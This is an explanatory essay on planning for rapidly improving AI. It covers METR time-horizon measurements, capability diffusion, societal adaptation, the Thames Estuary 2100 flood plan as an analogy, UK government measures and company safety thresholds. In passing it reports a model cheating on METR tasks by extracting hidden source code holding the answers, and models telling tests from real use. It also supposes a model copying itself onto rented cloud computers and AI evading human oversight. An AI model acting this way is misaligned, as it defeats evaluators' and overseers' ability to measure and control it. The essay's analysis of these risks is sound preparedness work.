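# Planning for AI that keeps getting more capable

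## Why plans for AI go out of date

Governments, companies and international bodies write plans for artificial intelligence (AI). These include laws, companies' own safety rules, and plans to prepare hospitals, power grids or labour markets for what AI systems may soon do. Planners have to assume something about what AI can do, but its abilities change while they draft, debate, fund and carry out the plan. By the time a plan takes effect, the AI in use often differs from the AI it was written for.

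Suppose a government adopts a plan that takes three years to carry out. A common measure of AI progress is the length of task a system can complete, counted in the hours a skilled human would need. If that length doubles every *d* months, it grows by a factor of 2^(*T*/*d*) over *T* months. Doubling every seven months gives about 35-fold growth in three years, and doubling every four months gives 512-fold. A system that can do an hour's work today would be able to do about a working week's by the end of the plan at the slower rate, or about three months' at the faster one.

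A doubling time of four months rather than seven changes the end point by a factor of about 15. The doubling may also stop, and if progress stalls, some of the money spent preparing for the fast case will be wasted. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), written with guidance from over 100 experts, describes everything from a plateau to a dramatic acceleration as plausible by 2030. Planners use the term "deep uncertainty" for situations like this one, where experts cannot agree on the probabilities of the outcomes that matter.

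### What the time horizon measures

Both doubling times come from METR, a non-profit in Berkeley, California, that evaluates AI models. Its 2025 paper *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* introduced the 50% time horizon, which is how long humans typically take to do tasks that a model completes with a 50% success rate. This is an attempt to measure capability, meaning what an AI system can do when someone uses it competently, even if no one yet does.

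METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes how to measure the time horizon of an AI agent (a model plus software that lets it use tools and act over many steps). METR first hires professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, with about five years of experience on average, and times them on most of its tasks. The length of a task is the geometric mean of the times of their successful attempts. The agent then attempts each task six times. METR fits a logistic curve to the results, which gives a probability of success that falls as tasks get longer. The 50% horizon is the task length at which the curve crosses 50%. The 80% horizon comes from the same curve and is much shorter.

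The time horizon measures the length of tasks by how long they take humans, not by how long an agent can work unattended. When agents succeed, they are usually several times faster than the humans. A two-hour horizon means an even chance of success averaged across two-hour tasks, but the chance varies from task to task. METR's first estimate for GPT-5, an OpenAI model released in August 2025, was 2 hours and 17 minutes. On tasks of about that length, GPT-5 always solved roughly a third, never solved another third, and was inconsistent on the rest. The human times come from people new to the task, who are closer to a freelancer in the first week than to an employee who knows the code. The tasks must also have answers that a program can mark, which excludes much of what people do at work.

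### How fast the horizon has grown

*Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Timothy B. Lee, 2026) gives rounded values from METR's chart as of April 2026.

| Model | Release | 50% time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | powered the original ChatGPT | 30 seconds |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 4 minutes |
| o1 | December 2024 | 40 minutes |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 12 hours |

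(GPT-5 moved from 2 hours 17 minutes to about 3 hours between METR's first estimate and this chart. In between, as METR (2026) explained, it re-estimated 14 models on a new set of tasks. The estimates mostly stayed within their earlier margins of error, but they did move.)

The 2025 paper found that time horizons had doubled about every seven months since 2019. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) added that the doubling time may have shortened to four months in 2024, the figure that press accounts of the chart now repeat. The table implies a doubling roughly every five months from GPT-4 to GPT-5.

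The last row is much less certain than the others. METR's confidence interval for Claude Opus 4.6 runs from 5 to 66 hours. If we take the GPT-5 value as exact, the low end would mean a doubling every eight months since GPT-5 and the high end a doubling every six weeks, a range too wide to be of much use to a planner.

METR is running out of tasks hard enough to measure the strongest models. To place a model on its scale, METR needs some tasks the model can do and some it can't, and the longest tasks in the original suite took humans about 16 hours. When a model solves most of the hardest tasks, METR has little data for estimating the upper end of the curve. In May 2026 METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, then Anthropic's strongest model, and posted a notice that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks.

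Cheating makes AI capabilities even harder to measure. When METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June, it detected a higher rate of cheating than in any other public model it had run on the same standard agent software. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. The model's estimated time horizon depended heavily on how METR detected and treated runs with cheating.

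In November 2026, METR published an update by Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, whose full title adds that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure". The update includes far longer tasks and more open-ended ones, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises a report in MIT Technology Review. Some capabilities still grow exponentially, but models did worse on tasks that call for judgement. When METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, its staff found none of the designs useful.

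### How much weight the trend can bear

Marcus objects in *Misplaced panic over AI progress* that the chart's tasks cover only software and that a 50% success rate is a low bar for anything one would want to rely on. Witkin, in *Against the METR graph*, calls the tasks contrived and the sample of human testers small and biased. METR concedes much of this, including that the tasks are artificial, but replies that the time horizons at 50% and 80% success have grown at very similar rates.

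Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, calculates from Google's and OpenAI's own records of staff AI use that models succeed 80% of the time only on tasks of about 9 minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI. He adjusted the OpenAI figure upwards to allow for ambiguous or unsolvable requests. On METR's chart, Claude Mythos Preview reaches four hours at the same success rate, and extrapolations to newer models are 33 times the OpenAI figure and 41 times Google's.

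A 33-fold gap is about five doublings. At one doubling every four months, it delays the same gains in real work by about 20 months. Naam also makes the stronger claim that the real-world horizon grows more slowly, which would widen the gap. If he is right, the 512-fold case is far too high for ordinary research work. But his evidence for the growth rate is thin, since it covers only June to October 2026 at one company.

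OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) gives a less gloomy reading of the company's own records. It estimates that agents' success on research tasks of two to four hours rose from 23% in March to 46% in October, and on tasks of four to eight hours from 13% to 35%. So the same company's agents can succeed 80% of the time on tasks of a quarter of an hour and 50% of the time on tasks of very roughly two hours. Which success rate matters depends on the use. An employer who wants to hand over a job needs high reliability, but a criminal who can try a hundred times and loses little by failing does not.

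The doubling time may change if AI takes over more of the research and engineering that produces the next AI systems (automated AI R&D). METR looked for this effect in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). By Naam's account, METR estimated that Anthropic's internal capability index rose 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as before, and judged that AI-assisted research probably accounted for most of the acceleration by October 2026. The economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano think higher spending explains much of it. Outsiders can hardly settle the question, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative.

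### Old capabilities spread while new ones appear

The time horizon tracks frontier models, the most capable at a given time. A plan also has to account for diffusion, the spread of a capability from its first developer to other developers and users. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) traces diffusion through the cost of training. OpenAI needed at least $4.6 million of computing to train GPT-3 in 2020. Two years later, the company Mosaic claimed to offer the same performance for a tenth of that. By 2024, 29 organisations had trained 56 models with more computing power than GPT-3.

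Better chips and algorithms bring last year's capabilities within reach of smaller developers, and let the largest spenders reach new capabilities with the same budget. A government that regulates every developer above a fixed level of capability will therefore have to regulate more and smaller developers each year, perhaps eventually including private individuals. Bernardi and colleagues consider that both impractical and undesirable. Rules that apply only to the leading developers at the time stay manageable for longer, but they don't cover the developers behind them.

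The price of a given level of AI performance falls over time, but the cost of using the best systems as heavily as possible can rise steeply. In October 2026, OpenAI's median researcher used $2,400 worth of AI a day at list prices, up 62% in a month, and the heaviest tenth used at least $23,000 worth. Mosaic's tenfold saving was a vendor's claim about one old model, so it shows that the price of a given performance is falling but is not a sound basis for assuming a particular rate in a plan.

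AI capabilities spread mainly through open-weight models. Their developers publish the trained parameters, so anyone with enough hardware can run and alter them, and even a small team can remove many safeguards cheaply. Nobody can recall such a model. Bengio and colleagues note that closed models are still more capable on average. The lag between open and closed models limits how long restrictions at the leading companies can keep a capability out of general circulation. It also limits the adaptation buffer, which is the time defenders have to prepare between a dangerous capability's first appearance and its wide availability. Defenders had to prepare when Claude Mythos Preview appeared.

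That lag can change, because it depends on what a handful of companies decide to publish and how well they secure their models. In 2023 Meta's Llama model leaked onto the internet one week after Meta began sharing it with researchers on request. A successful theft of a model's weights would eliminate the lag for that model. Bengio and colleagues knew of no confirmed theft of model weights as of December 2025, but they cite research suggesting that AI data centres may not withstand the most sophisticated attackers.

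### Three ways a plan expires

Some plans go out of date because they depend on one model. An agency may restrict a particular system or rely on its safeguards. Once the maker releases a successor, or another developer builds an equally capable system without those safeguards, the plan covers a product that no longer matters much.

Other plans depend on one test. Many safety policies set a capability threshold, a level of capability at which stronger safeguards become necessary. They attach an if-then commitment, under which the company or agency takes a stated protective step if a model reaches the threshold. This works only if someone can tell when that happens. Suppose a ministry had chosen a METR horizon of 40 hours as its threshold in early 2025, when the best models managed about an hour. By May 2026, METR could no longer have told the ministry reliably whether a model had reached it.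 Bengio and colleagues add that models now more often distinguish tests from real use, so a dangerous capability could go unnoticed before release. Which model is ahead also depends on the test. Jaeho Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* puts OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra first on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks, with 166 points to 164 for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1. On software engineering alone, Claude Fable 5.1 leads 167 to 164.

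A plan may also depend on one company's promise. Bengio and colleagues counted twelve companies that published or updated frontier safety frameworks in 2025, and most such efforts remain voluntary. A voluntary promise holds only for as long as the company keeps it, and it doesn't bind competitors that never made it. The French developer Mistral, for instance, has released some model weights without safeguards so that users can test and refine their own.

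It helps to separate developer conduct from the effects of the technology. Conduct is what an AI company chose to do or not do, such as which tools it gave an agent, how closely it watched the agent, and when it released the model. The effects of the technology are what the same capability makes possible for anyone who has it. Real incidents tend to involve both, as with the OpenAI agent in Australia's Medicare portal. If every leading company behaved impeccably, that would end the harms caused by their carelessness, but not the harms from a capability that thousands of other people also have.

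### Adapting society instead of the model

Bernardi and colleagues wrote their framework to address the harms that remain. They divide the process that leads to harm into five stages: someone develops a capability, it spreads, someone uses it in a way that could do harm, a first harm occurs, and wider damage follows. Measures at the first two stages change the model or who can get it. Adaptation takes the capability and its spread as given and reduces the expected harm by changing society.

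Their running example is spear phishing, in which a criminal writes deceptive emails tailored to particular people, and AI does the writing.

- Avoidance makes the harmful use harder or less attractive. A company can keep the names and contact details of its staff out of criminals' reach.
- Defence accepts that the emails will come and lowers the chance that they work, for instance through staff training and software that flags suspicious messages.
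- Remedy limits the damage once someone has fallen for one. *Resilience and Adaptation to Advanced AI*, a plain-language companion to the paper, suggests insurance or compensation for the victims.

A compensation scheme works the same way whichever model wrote the email and whoever built it, which is the best reason to expect such measures to outlast a rule about one model. But adaptation can also go out of date. Training staff to look for clumsy spelling is useless against a system that spells perfectly. Human review of important AI decisions works only while reviewers can follow those decisions. Bernardi and colleagues list such review as a defence, but they also warn that AI output may become hard for humans alone to supervise.

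Bernardi and colleagues therefore propose a repeating cycle rather than a fixed list of measures. Society identifies and assesses the risks, identifies and assesses possible responses, carries out the suitable ones, measures whether they work, and then starts again. The companion essay cites road safety as an encouraging precedent. Deaths began to fall around 1970 even though the number of vehicles kept growing, thanks to seat belts, crumple zones, speed limits and changed attitudes to drink-driving. Smoking is a less encouraging precedent, since measures took decades to follow once people widely understood the danger. A society that needs three years to complete one round of the cycle has the same problem as one with a three-year plan. Bernardi and colleagues therefore want adaptation alongside controls on models, partly because a staged release, in which a company widens access step by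 step, gives society more time to adapt. They do not claim that the particular measures they list would work.

Bernardi and colleagues define resilience as the capacity to keep this cycle going. Bengio and colleagues define it more broadly, as how well a society's systems can "resist, absorb, recover from, and adapt to shocks and harms", which makes adaptation one of four functions. Multi-factor authentication, for example, helps an organisation resist cyberattacks. Dividing its network into sealed segments lets it absorb an intrusion and keep essential services running. Offline backups let it recover without paying a ransom, and reporting incidents to a competent body helps everyone adapt before the next attack.

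They call present efforts "uneven and largely untested". Incident response in cybersecurity is fairly mature, while tools that detect AI-generated content are still at an early stage. For most measures there is little concrete evidence that they work against AI-related harm, and much of the case for them comes from experience with disasters, disease and climate.

Funding for AI resilience is also short. The UK AI Security Institute has awarded grants totalling up to £4 million for projects that safeguard societal systems. The OpenAI Foundation has pledged $25 billion, but AI resilience is only one of the causes the pledge covers. By comparison, private investors put $33.9 billion into generative AI in 2024, and OpenAI's Stargate data-centre project involves pledges of $500 billion over four years. Bengio and colleagues argue that resilience is underfunded because its benefits are spread across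 everyone, so no single actor has much reason to pay for it, and because AI developers bear only part of the losses if things go wrong.

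## Flood defence on the Thames and Britain's preparations for AI

London already has a public plan for a danger that keeps growing at an uncertain rate. In 2002 the Environment Agency, which manages flood risk in England, began planning how to protect London and the Thames estuary from the sea until 2100. It published Thames Estuary 2100 in 2012 and finished the first full revision in 2023. The Agency follows much the same repeating cycle that Bernardi and colleagues propose for AI. It has completed one cycle, so we can see which dates in the plan changed and why.

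### How the Thames plan works

London's main flood danger is a North Sea storm, which can drive extra water up the Thames estuary on top of a high tide. The Thames Barrier, a line of movable gates across the river in east London, closes to keep these storm tides out of the city. About 330 km of walls and embankments hold back ordinary tides upstream of the Barrier and all tides downstream. Engineers designed the system in the 20th century for the water levels they expected then.

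The planners worked with a range of forecasts. The Environment Agency's *TE2100 Plan* (2012) put the likely rise in sea level over the next century at 20 to 90 cm, with 2 metres as a highly unlikely extreme. The planners also tested their options against a worst case in which the highest water level in a storm was 2.7 metres above the present one. This worst case had been 4.2 metres until research with the Met Office and others lowered it, which allowed the planners to drop the idea of a barrage that would shut out the tide permanently.

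The planners divided the work into stages instead of building one defence at the start that was big enough for the end of the century. They rejected a single defence as expensive and damaging to the environment, and it might have left London with a "white elephant" if the sea rose more slowly than predicted. They expected to spend £1.5 billion in the first 25 years, £1.8 billion in the next 15, and £6 to £7 billion on works to protect London into the 22nd century.

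For that last and most expensive stage, the planners kept four types of option open: improve the existing defences, let some marshes flood to lower the peak of a storm tide, build a new barrier downstream, or build a barrier with locks for ships. Improving the existing defences and building a new barrier require the same works until 2070, so London could start without choosing between them.

Keeping options open takes land and money. The Environment Agency's *Managing future flood risk and Thames Barrier*, part of the current plan, explains that until the Agency chooses between the options, it will need rights to land for all of them, in an estuary where demand for land is very high. The 2012 planners also wanted new walls to have foundations strong enough to carry higher walls later. These foundations cost more at first but can save a good deal of money over the life of the wall.

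To know when to act, the Agency monitors ten indicators, which the 2012 planners called "triggers for change". A trigger is an observable value or event that starts a measure agreed in advance. The indicators include mean sea level, peak storm tides and river flows. Most of the others concern London itself, such as the condition of the walls, how often the Barrier closes, how many people live on the floodplain and how the public feels about flood risk. According to the Environment Agency's *Taking an adaptive approach*, staff review the indicators every five years and update the plan every ten. The 2012 plan also allows an earlier review if an indicator changes a lot.

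A single bad reading does not start building work. The Barrier can close about 50 times a year on average before engineers run short of time to maintain it. In the winter of 2013–14 it closed 50 times because the rivers were unusually full. A trigger set at 50 closures in any one year would have started major works then. The Environment Agency's *Thames Estuary 2100* (2021), a summary of the first five-year review, records that the reviewers found no trend in closures and did not change the dates.

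### How a decision date moves

A big barrier takes decades to plan and build, so the most important date is the last one on which London can decide to build it. If the sea rises by *r* a year, and a defence stops giving the required protection once the sea has risen by *H*, that threshold is *H*/*r* years away. If planning and building take *L* years, London has *H*/*r* − *L* years left to decide.

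Suppose that in 2020 the threshold was another 180 mm of sea-level rise away and that the lead time was 30 years. (I chose 180 mm to keep the sums simple. The Agency uses projections in which the rise speeds up over time.) The Agency's ten-year monitoring review, also called *Thames Estuary 2100* (2021), reported that the sea at Southend rose by about 3.6 mm a year between 1990 and 2018. At that rate the sea reaches the threshold in 2070, and London has to decide by 2040. If the next review finds 4.5 mm a year, the threshold moves to 2060 and the decision to 2030, so an extra 0.9 mm a year leaves London ten years less to decide. At 7.2 mm a year, the sea reaches the threshold in 2045, and London should have decided by 2015.

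The real dates moved as follows between the two versions of the plan.

| Step | 2012 plan | 2023 plan |
|---|---|---|
| Raise defences downstream of the Barrier | 2040 | 2040 |
| Raise defences upstream of the Barrier | 2065 | 2050 |
| Decide what to do about the Barrier | 2050 | 2040 |
| Have the new arrangement working | 2070 | 2070 |
| Raise upstream defences again | 2100 | 2090 |

The upstream walls fit the worked example fairly well. The 2021 review warned that this date might become earlier, because the Agency was now using a higher projection of sea-level rise (1.15 metres between 1990 and 2100) and a higher starting level for ordinary high tides. The required wall heights stayed the same, and the Agency changed only the dates by which owners have to reach them.

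The date for deciding on the Barrier moved earlier for a different reason. London still needs the new arrangement by 2070, but the Environment Agency's *Major updates to Thames Estuary 2100 from 2012 to 2023* explains that an earlier decision leaves enough time for planning and approval. In the formula, *L* grew from 20 years to 30. The Agency also raised its estimate of the planning time for downstream walls from 5 years to between 10 and 15. So a good part of what the planners learned in ten years was how slowly they and their partners work, and they would have had to learn that even if the sea had risen exactly as they expected.

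The same arithmetic works for AI, except that the quantity doubles instead of rising by a steady amount. If the best models have a time horizon of *h* hours, and the horizon doubles every *d* months, they will reach a dangerous level of *H* hours in *d* × log₂(*H*/*h*) months. METR estimated a horizon of 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6. If a ministry wants a defence ready before models reach 160 hours, about a working month, it has 3.7 doublings left, or 26 months if each takes seven months and 15 months if each takes four. If the defence takes 18 months to build, the ministry has eight months left to decide in the slower case and is already three months late in the faster one.

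The ministry could also calculate the reading that should start the work, which is *H* divided by 2^(*L*/*d*), with *L* now in months. This trigger is about 27 hours if the horizon doubles every seven months, and about 7 hours if it doubles every four. It has to be set far below the dangerous level, and how far depends on a growth rate that nobody knows well. A 27-hour trigger would also have been outside METR's reliable range for much of 2026.

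### Planning without a forecast

The Thames plan is an early example of a wider method called decision making under deep uncertainty. Planners who use it start with a wide range of futures rather than asking which is most likely. They test each possible measure in all of them and look for the conditions under which it fails. They tend to prefer measures that do reasonably well in most futures, along with cheap protection against the worst ones. Then they agree on what to monitor and what would make them change the plan.

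Mengesha, Collins and colleagues (2026), in *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness*, contrast this with "predict-then-act", in which a government ranks dangers by likelihood and impact and prepares for those at the top. Britain prepared for pandemics this way, and influenza headed its risk register from 2008 to 2020. That was the right kind of danger, but the plans failed against COVID-19 because they did not allow for a disease that people without symptoms could pass on.

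For AI, Mengesha and colleagues propose that governments plan around what they would need to be able to do. Suppose an unreleased model copies itself onto rented cloud computers. Planners can ask who would notice, which agency would be in charge, and what legal power it would have to get the computers switched off, without agreeing on how likely this scenario is.

They begin with a library of just under 30 scenarios in four classes: loss of control over AI, concentration of power, AI combined with biology, and AI combined with cyberattacks. For each class they choose three yes-or-no questions and look for a scenario to fit each of the eight combinations of answers. For cyberattacks, the questions are whether someone intends the harm, whether many actors have the AI capability, and whether a human approves the decisive action. The questions are meant to stop planners from filling the library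 with whatever worries them most at the time. Of 15 American national planning scenarios from the mid-2000s, 12 were about terrorism.

They then list 65 response capabilities, which are things a government may have to do in a crisis. Each consists of an action and a target, such as cutting off the deployment of a model. Raters answer three yes-or-no questions about each pair of scenario and capability: whether the scenario calls for the capability, whether a competent government could improvise it in time, and whether the response would fail without it. They also score how well it would work and how much damage it would do to others, each on a three-point scale. A government can then apply its own rule to the results, such as choosing the capabilities that help in the most scenarios without much harm, or only those that would change the course of the crisis.

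The team itself rated only 13 of the 65 response capabilities, each at most twice. It judged that 12 of them would generally need advance preparation. Governments would need something they could not improvise in 62% of the pairings for loss of control, 57% for concentration of power, 38% for biology and 36% for cyberattacks. The lower figures for biology and cyberattacks make sense because health and cyber agencies already exist. Getting the right institutions to work together and acting jointly with other countries ranked near the top under almost every rule. They did not under the rule that counts only decisive measures, where mobilising institutions helped in just 4% of scenarios and containing a deployed model helped in 32%.

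Mengesha and colleagues treat these numbers as illustrations. I would put even less weight on their finding that some loss-of-control scenarios need up to 12 of the 13 response capabilities at once, which would mean that a single gap could make the whole response fail. They also count a capability as necessary if other measures depend on it, which raises the number. Their library is also weighted towards fast progress. Every scenario fits at least two of the five possible worlds that the British government described for 2030, but most don't fit the one called "Slow Burn", so the library would be much less useful to a government that expects AI progress to stall.

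Their practical advice doesn't depend much on the scores. They suggest that governments name a lead institution for each type of crisis and check which working contacts they have with AI companies, suppliers and foreign regulators. Both are low-regret measures, meaning they cost little or still help if the feared development doesn't happen.

Mengesha and colleagues acknowledge that their method identifies what a government should be able to do, but not when it should start paying for it. The Thames plan handles this with dates that depend on measurements. An AI plan would similarly need to specify how long each response capability takes to build and which reading should trigger the work.

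### Different triggers for different measures

In *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a report for the American research organisation RAND, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) argue that the right reading of AI's progress depends on the measure used. They distinguish between what AI can do, how widely people deploy it and how society changes as a result. These stages may be far apart. In a 2023 survey of AI researchers, the median forecast was 2047 for machines outperforming humans at every task and 2116 for the full automation of labour. How the question is framed can shift such answers by 10 to 15 years, far too little to explain the 69-year gap.

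For safety and security, Sarma and colleagues would therefore watch capability, and in particular whether a new capability changes the balance between attackers and defenders. A government that waited for unemployment figures before protecting hospitals from AI-assisted cyberattacks would act much too late. Help for workers can wait until effects appear in the labour market, such as lost jobs or shifts in productivity, because a national retraining scheme started on the day a model passed an accountancy exam would probably come too early and retrain the wrong people.

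Sarma and colleagues also give examples of events that should make planners stop assuming slow progress. One is an AI system that can complete software projects of several weeks on its own, and another is AI substantially automating more than half of AI research. These are clearer triggers than "when AI becomes dangerous", although people could disagree about what "substantially" means. Sarma and colleagues consider even annual assessments too slow if very powerful systems may arrive before 2030. They would follow several imperfect indicators in close to real time.

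Most of the Thames indicators concern the state of London rather than the rising water, and an AI plan needs an equivalent for them too. The Societal Capacity Assessment Framework, which researchers proposed in 2025, would use indicators to measure a country's vulnerability to AI-related harm, its capacity to cope when harm occurs, and its capacity to adapt afterwards. To measure readiness for cyberattacks on hospitals, assessors might count how many hospitals run outdated software, how many can treat patients while their network is down, and how many months it takes to replace a weak system.

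Officials can count these things even when nobody can say exactly how capable the newest model is. The months it takes to replace a system are also a lead time, and the Thames planners underestimated theirs. But a country could measure its readiness for the wrong danger, as Britain did when it planned for influenza.

### What Britain has done so far

The British government publishes a risk register, which draws on a National Security Risk Assessment. According to Mengesha and colleagues, the assessment leaves out emerging risks more than two years ahead and any risk with a yearly likelihood below 1 in 100,000. Two years can be too short a horizon, even in a field that changes as fast as AI, because a response that takes three years to build would come a year late if work began only when the risk was listed. The register also treats AI as a chronic risk, a slow pressure on society, which gives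 officials little reason to plan for a sudden AI crisis.

The Resilience Action Plan of July 2025 added something closer to the Thames method. Under it, the Cabinet Office runs a National Capabilities Assessment, which examines what the government can do in an emergency, whatever the cause. The 2026 assessment covered all 23 national response capabilities and for the first time included a red team to look for weaknesses. Mengesha and colleagues consider the assessment the only way Britain could currently prepare for an acute AI crisis. They also found that the government had not made anyone responsible for working out across departments which response capabilities AI calls for.

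On 12 October 2026 Kanishka Narayan, the minister for AI, announced further measures in *Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026), a written statement to Parliament. He described AI as increasingly capable and autonomous but gave no rate of progress.

The AI Security Institute, the government's testing body, has more than 100 technical specialists and was evaluating the latest models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon. Its tests can warn the government early only if it gets the models early. Narayan said ministers had spent weeks working with AI companies and the American government to keep access to models before release. This part of the programme therefore depends on developers' cooperation, and access seems to rest on agreement rather than a legal right.

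The Environment Agency maintains only 12% of the fixed flood defences on the Thames estuary. Private owners and other organisations maintain the rest. In London, an 1879 act allows the Agency to repair a neglected wall and charge the owner. Outside the area the act covers, the Agency has no express power to force an owner to do the work. Similarly, British ministers appear to have no express power to force AI developers to give access to unreleased models.

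The government is also planning how to respond when AI agents cause serious harm, with the National Cyber Security Centre and the AI Security Institute among those involved. The Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026) warns that a major incident could unfold faster and spread more widely than those governments are set up to handle. If so, officials will have little time to work out who is in charge, so they have to prepare beforehand. A response team is useful whichever company built the agent, and whether the cause was carelessness, misuse or an unforeseen fault.

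Narayan announced an extension of the programme that uses AI to find weaknesses in government software, after pilots dealt with 1,352 of them. The programme also protects the public whoever the attacker is.

The Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which was in the House of Lords at the time, covers essential services such as health, energy and drinking water. The government was considering changes to the Bill and the rules around it so that organisations identify and report near misses, in which an AI system almost causes harm. The government also wants these services to be better protected against loss of control, where an AI system evades human oversight. If operators notice near misses and are willing to report them, the reports could become one of Britain's better indicators, because near misses should be more common than disasters and can show a trend sooner.

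The last measure in the statement is verification, which means checking developers' claims about how they built, tested and run their systems. Narayan said the government would explore how British expertise in hardware could help. If the verification techniques work, ministers would have to rely less on developers' word. For now this is mostly an intention, and the Cabinet Office promised more detail in the coming months.

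In the upcoming National Cyber Action Plan, the security minister is to set out the government's approach to cyber security in the age of AI. Narayan said the plan would include a call to action for all organisations. A call to action is weaker than the act of 1879, and how much the plan can achieve will depend partly on whether it gives companies duties or only advice.

The October measures are sensible, and several would remain useful with much stronger AI, but unlike the Thames plan, they lack dates. Narayan named no level of AI capability at which the government would do more, and no deadline for the agent response to be ready. He promised to keep Parliament informed, but the statement sets no schedule for reviewing the measures. He called them first steps, so the dates may follow. Until they do, if the government falls behind, no one will be able to point to a missed deadline.

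### How AI differs from the sea

The Environment Agency can draw on tide records for Southend that go back to 1911. The yearly figures are noisy, and the measured rate of sea-level rise depends on the period chosen, but the unit of measurement is fixed. AI progress has no comparable record. METR's time horizon goes back only to models from 2019, and the estimates change when METR changes its tasks.

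AI capabilities are also changing much faster than the sea level. At the recent rate, the sea at Southend rises about 18 mm between one five-year review and the next. Over the same five years, AI's time horizon would grow about 380-fold even at the slower of METR's two doubling rates. Five-yearly reviews would be far too infrequent for AI, so a government would have to check its indicators every few months and hold an extra review whenever a new model does much better than expected.

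AI capability can also increase suddenly. A developer may train a much stronger model and use it internally for months before outsiders can test it. The Thames planners face a similar risk, because Antarctic ice could make the sea rise much faster than they expect, but even their extreme case of 2 metres is spread over a century. Forecasts for AI are less stable too. In the survey that Sarma and colleagues cite, the median date for machines that outperform humans at every task moved 13 years earlier between 2022 and 2023. The Agency has kept the date for replacing or upgrading the Barrier at 2070 since 2012.

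Early action is also harder to justify for AI than for flooding. The Agency expects sea levels to keep rising for centuries under every climate scenario, so London will eventually need any wall it builds too soon. An early AI defence may never be needed if AI progress levels off, so I don't think AI planners can copy the Agency's practice of fixing the heights of its defences and changing only the dates. They have to be able to cancel a stage, and should spend first on things they would want anyway, such as backups and secure software.

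The Thames plan also has no effect on how fast the sea rises, whereas AI developers read policy and respond to it. This sometimes helps, because a government can ask a company to delay a model or require it to by law. The Environment Agency has no such influence over the world's greenhouse gas emissions. The 2012 planners wrote that adaptation would cost more the more the climate changed, so cutting emissions made good economic sense. People who want to slow AI down can make the same argument, and they have fewer parties to persuade because there are fewer than about a dozen companies at the frontier.

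Developers' responses can also distort the measurements. Nobody gains by making a tide gauge read low, but a company has a reason to keep a test score down if a higher one would oblige it to adopt expensive safeguards. It might stay just below the threshold, choose an easier test, or dispute what the result means, and it could do any of these without being dishonest. Government testers with their own access to the models would help, and so would several different indicators, because a company would find it harder to keep all of them down.

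## Anthropic's and OpenAI's safety thresholds

The leading AI companies have plans that, like the Thames plan, tie action to a measurement instead of a date. Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023, and OpenAI published its Preparedness Framework that December. In 2026, models from both companies reached or came close to some of the most serious thresholds in these plans. Anthropic rewrote its plan in February, and OpenAI announced in August that it would rewrite its own.

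### How an if-then commitment works

Both companies built their plans around if-then commitments. Holden Karnofsky made the case for these in *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024). People who disagree about how fast AI will improve can still agree on what a company should do if a dangerous capability appears. A complete commitment has four parts, as in Anthropic's original approach to chemical and biological weapons:

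- The threshold is a model that can significantly help someone with, say, an undergraduate science degree to make and use a weapon capable of catastrophic damage.
- Tests tell the company whether a model has reached the threshold.
- The safeguards include classifiers, which are programs that screen requests and answers, and protection against theft of the model's weights.
- If the safeguards are not ready, the company does not train or release the model until they are.

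A company can promise all this without forecasting AI progress. If progress stalls, no model reaches the threshold and the company doesn't have to pay for the safeguards. If progress speeds up, the company needs the safeguards sooner. But it has to be able to tell when a model reaches the threshold, build the safeguards in time, and wait if they are late.

### Anthropic's policy before 2026

Anthropic originally promised not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without safeguards that would keep the risks below acceptable levels, and it repeated the promise in its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025). To carry it out, the company defined a scale of AI Safety Levels (ASLs), each with required controls. It planned to test its models every three months, and wanted a warning while a model would still need roughly six times as much computing power to reach a threshold.

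Over the next two years, Anthropic kept the promise but loosened the rules around it. In October 2024 it extended the testing interval to six months because three months had forced its teams to rush. It dropped the sixfold margin because nobody knew how to calculate the right one. It also replaced fixed tests with a written argument that a model was far enough from each threshold. In its public log of policy changes, Anthropic (2026) admits several lapses in the first year. One round of tests was three days late, and some tests left out basic techniques for getting a model to perform at its best. Anthropic judged that these lapses posed minimal risk.

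In May 2025 Anthropic applied the third level, ASL-3, for the first time. It could no longer rule out that its new model, Claude Opus 4, had crossed the threshold for chemical and biological weapons, though it had not established that the model had done so. In the same month it narrowed the ASL-3 security standard, which no longer required it to stop sophisticated insiders from stealing a model. Anthropic argued that would-be weapon makers were more likely to get round the model's safeguards with clever prompts than to steal it. That is plausible, but Anthropic relaxed the standard just as it first had to meet it.

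The threshold for automated AI R&D was harder to assess. On 10 February 2026 Anthropic judged that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed it, but said that a crossing was increasingly difficult to rule out and that the assessments were "more subjective than we would like".

### Why Anthropic dropped the pledge to pause

Two weeks later Anthropic replaced the whole policy. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) explains the change as a collective action problem, because the risk to society depends on what all developers do. If one careful company stops while the others carry on, the developers with the weakest protections set the pace, and the careful company loses its ability to do safety research on the best models. In its announcement, which MarketNews reposted, Anthropic gave further reasons: the thresholds had proved vaguer than it expected, regulation was slow, and one company could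 hardly meet the higher safety levels alone.

Anthropic therefore separated what it will do regardless of its rivals from what it thinks every frontier developer should do.

| What AI systems can do | What Anthropic plans to do alone | What it recommends for all developers |
|---|---|---|
| Help people with basic training make chemical or biological weapons | Maintain or improve its ASL-3 protections | Show that individuals and small teams will not become much more likely to cause a catastrophe |
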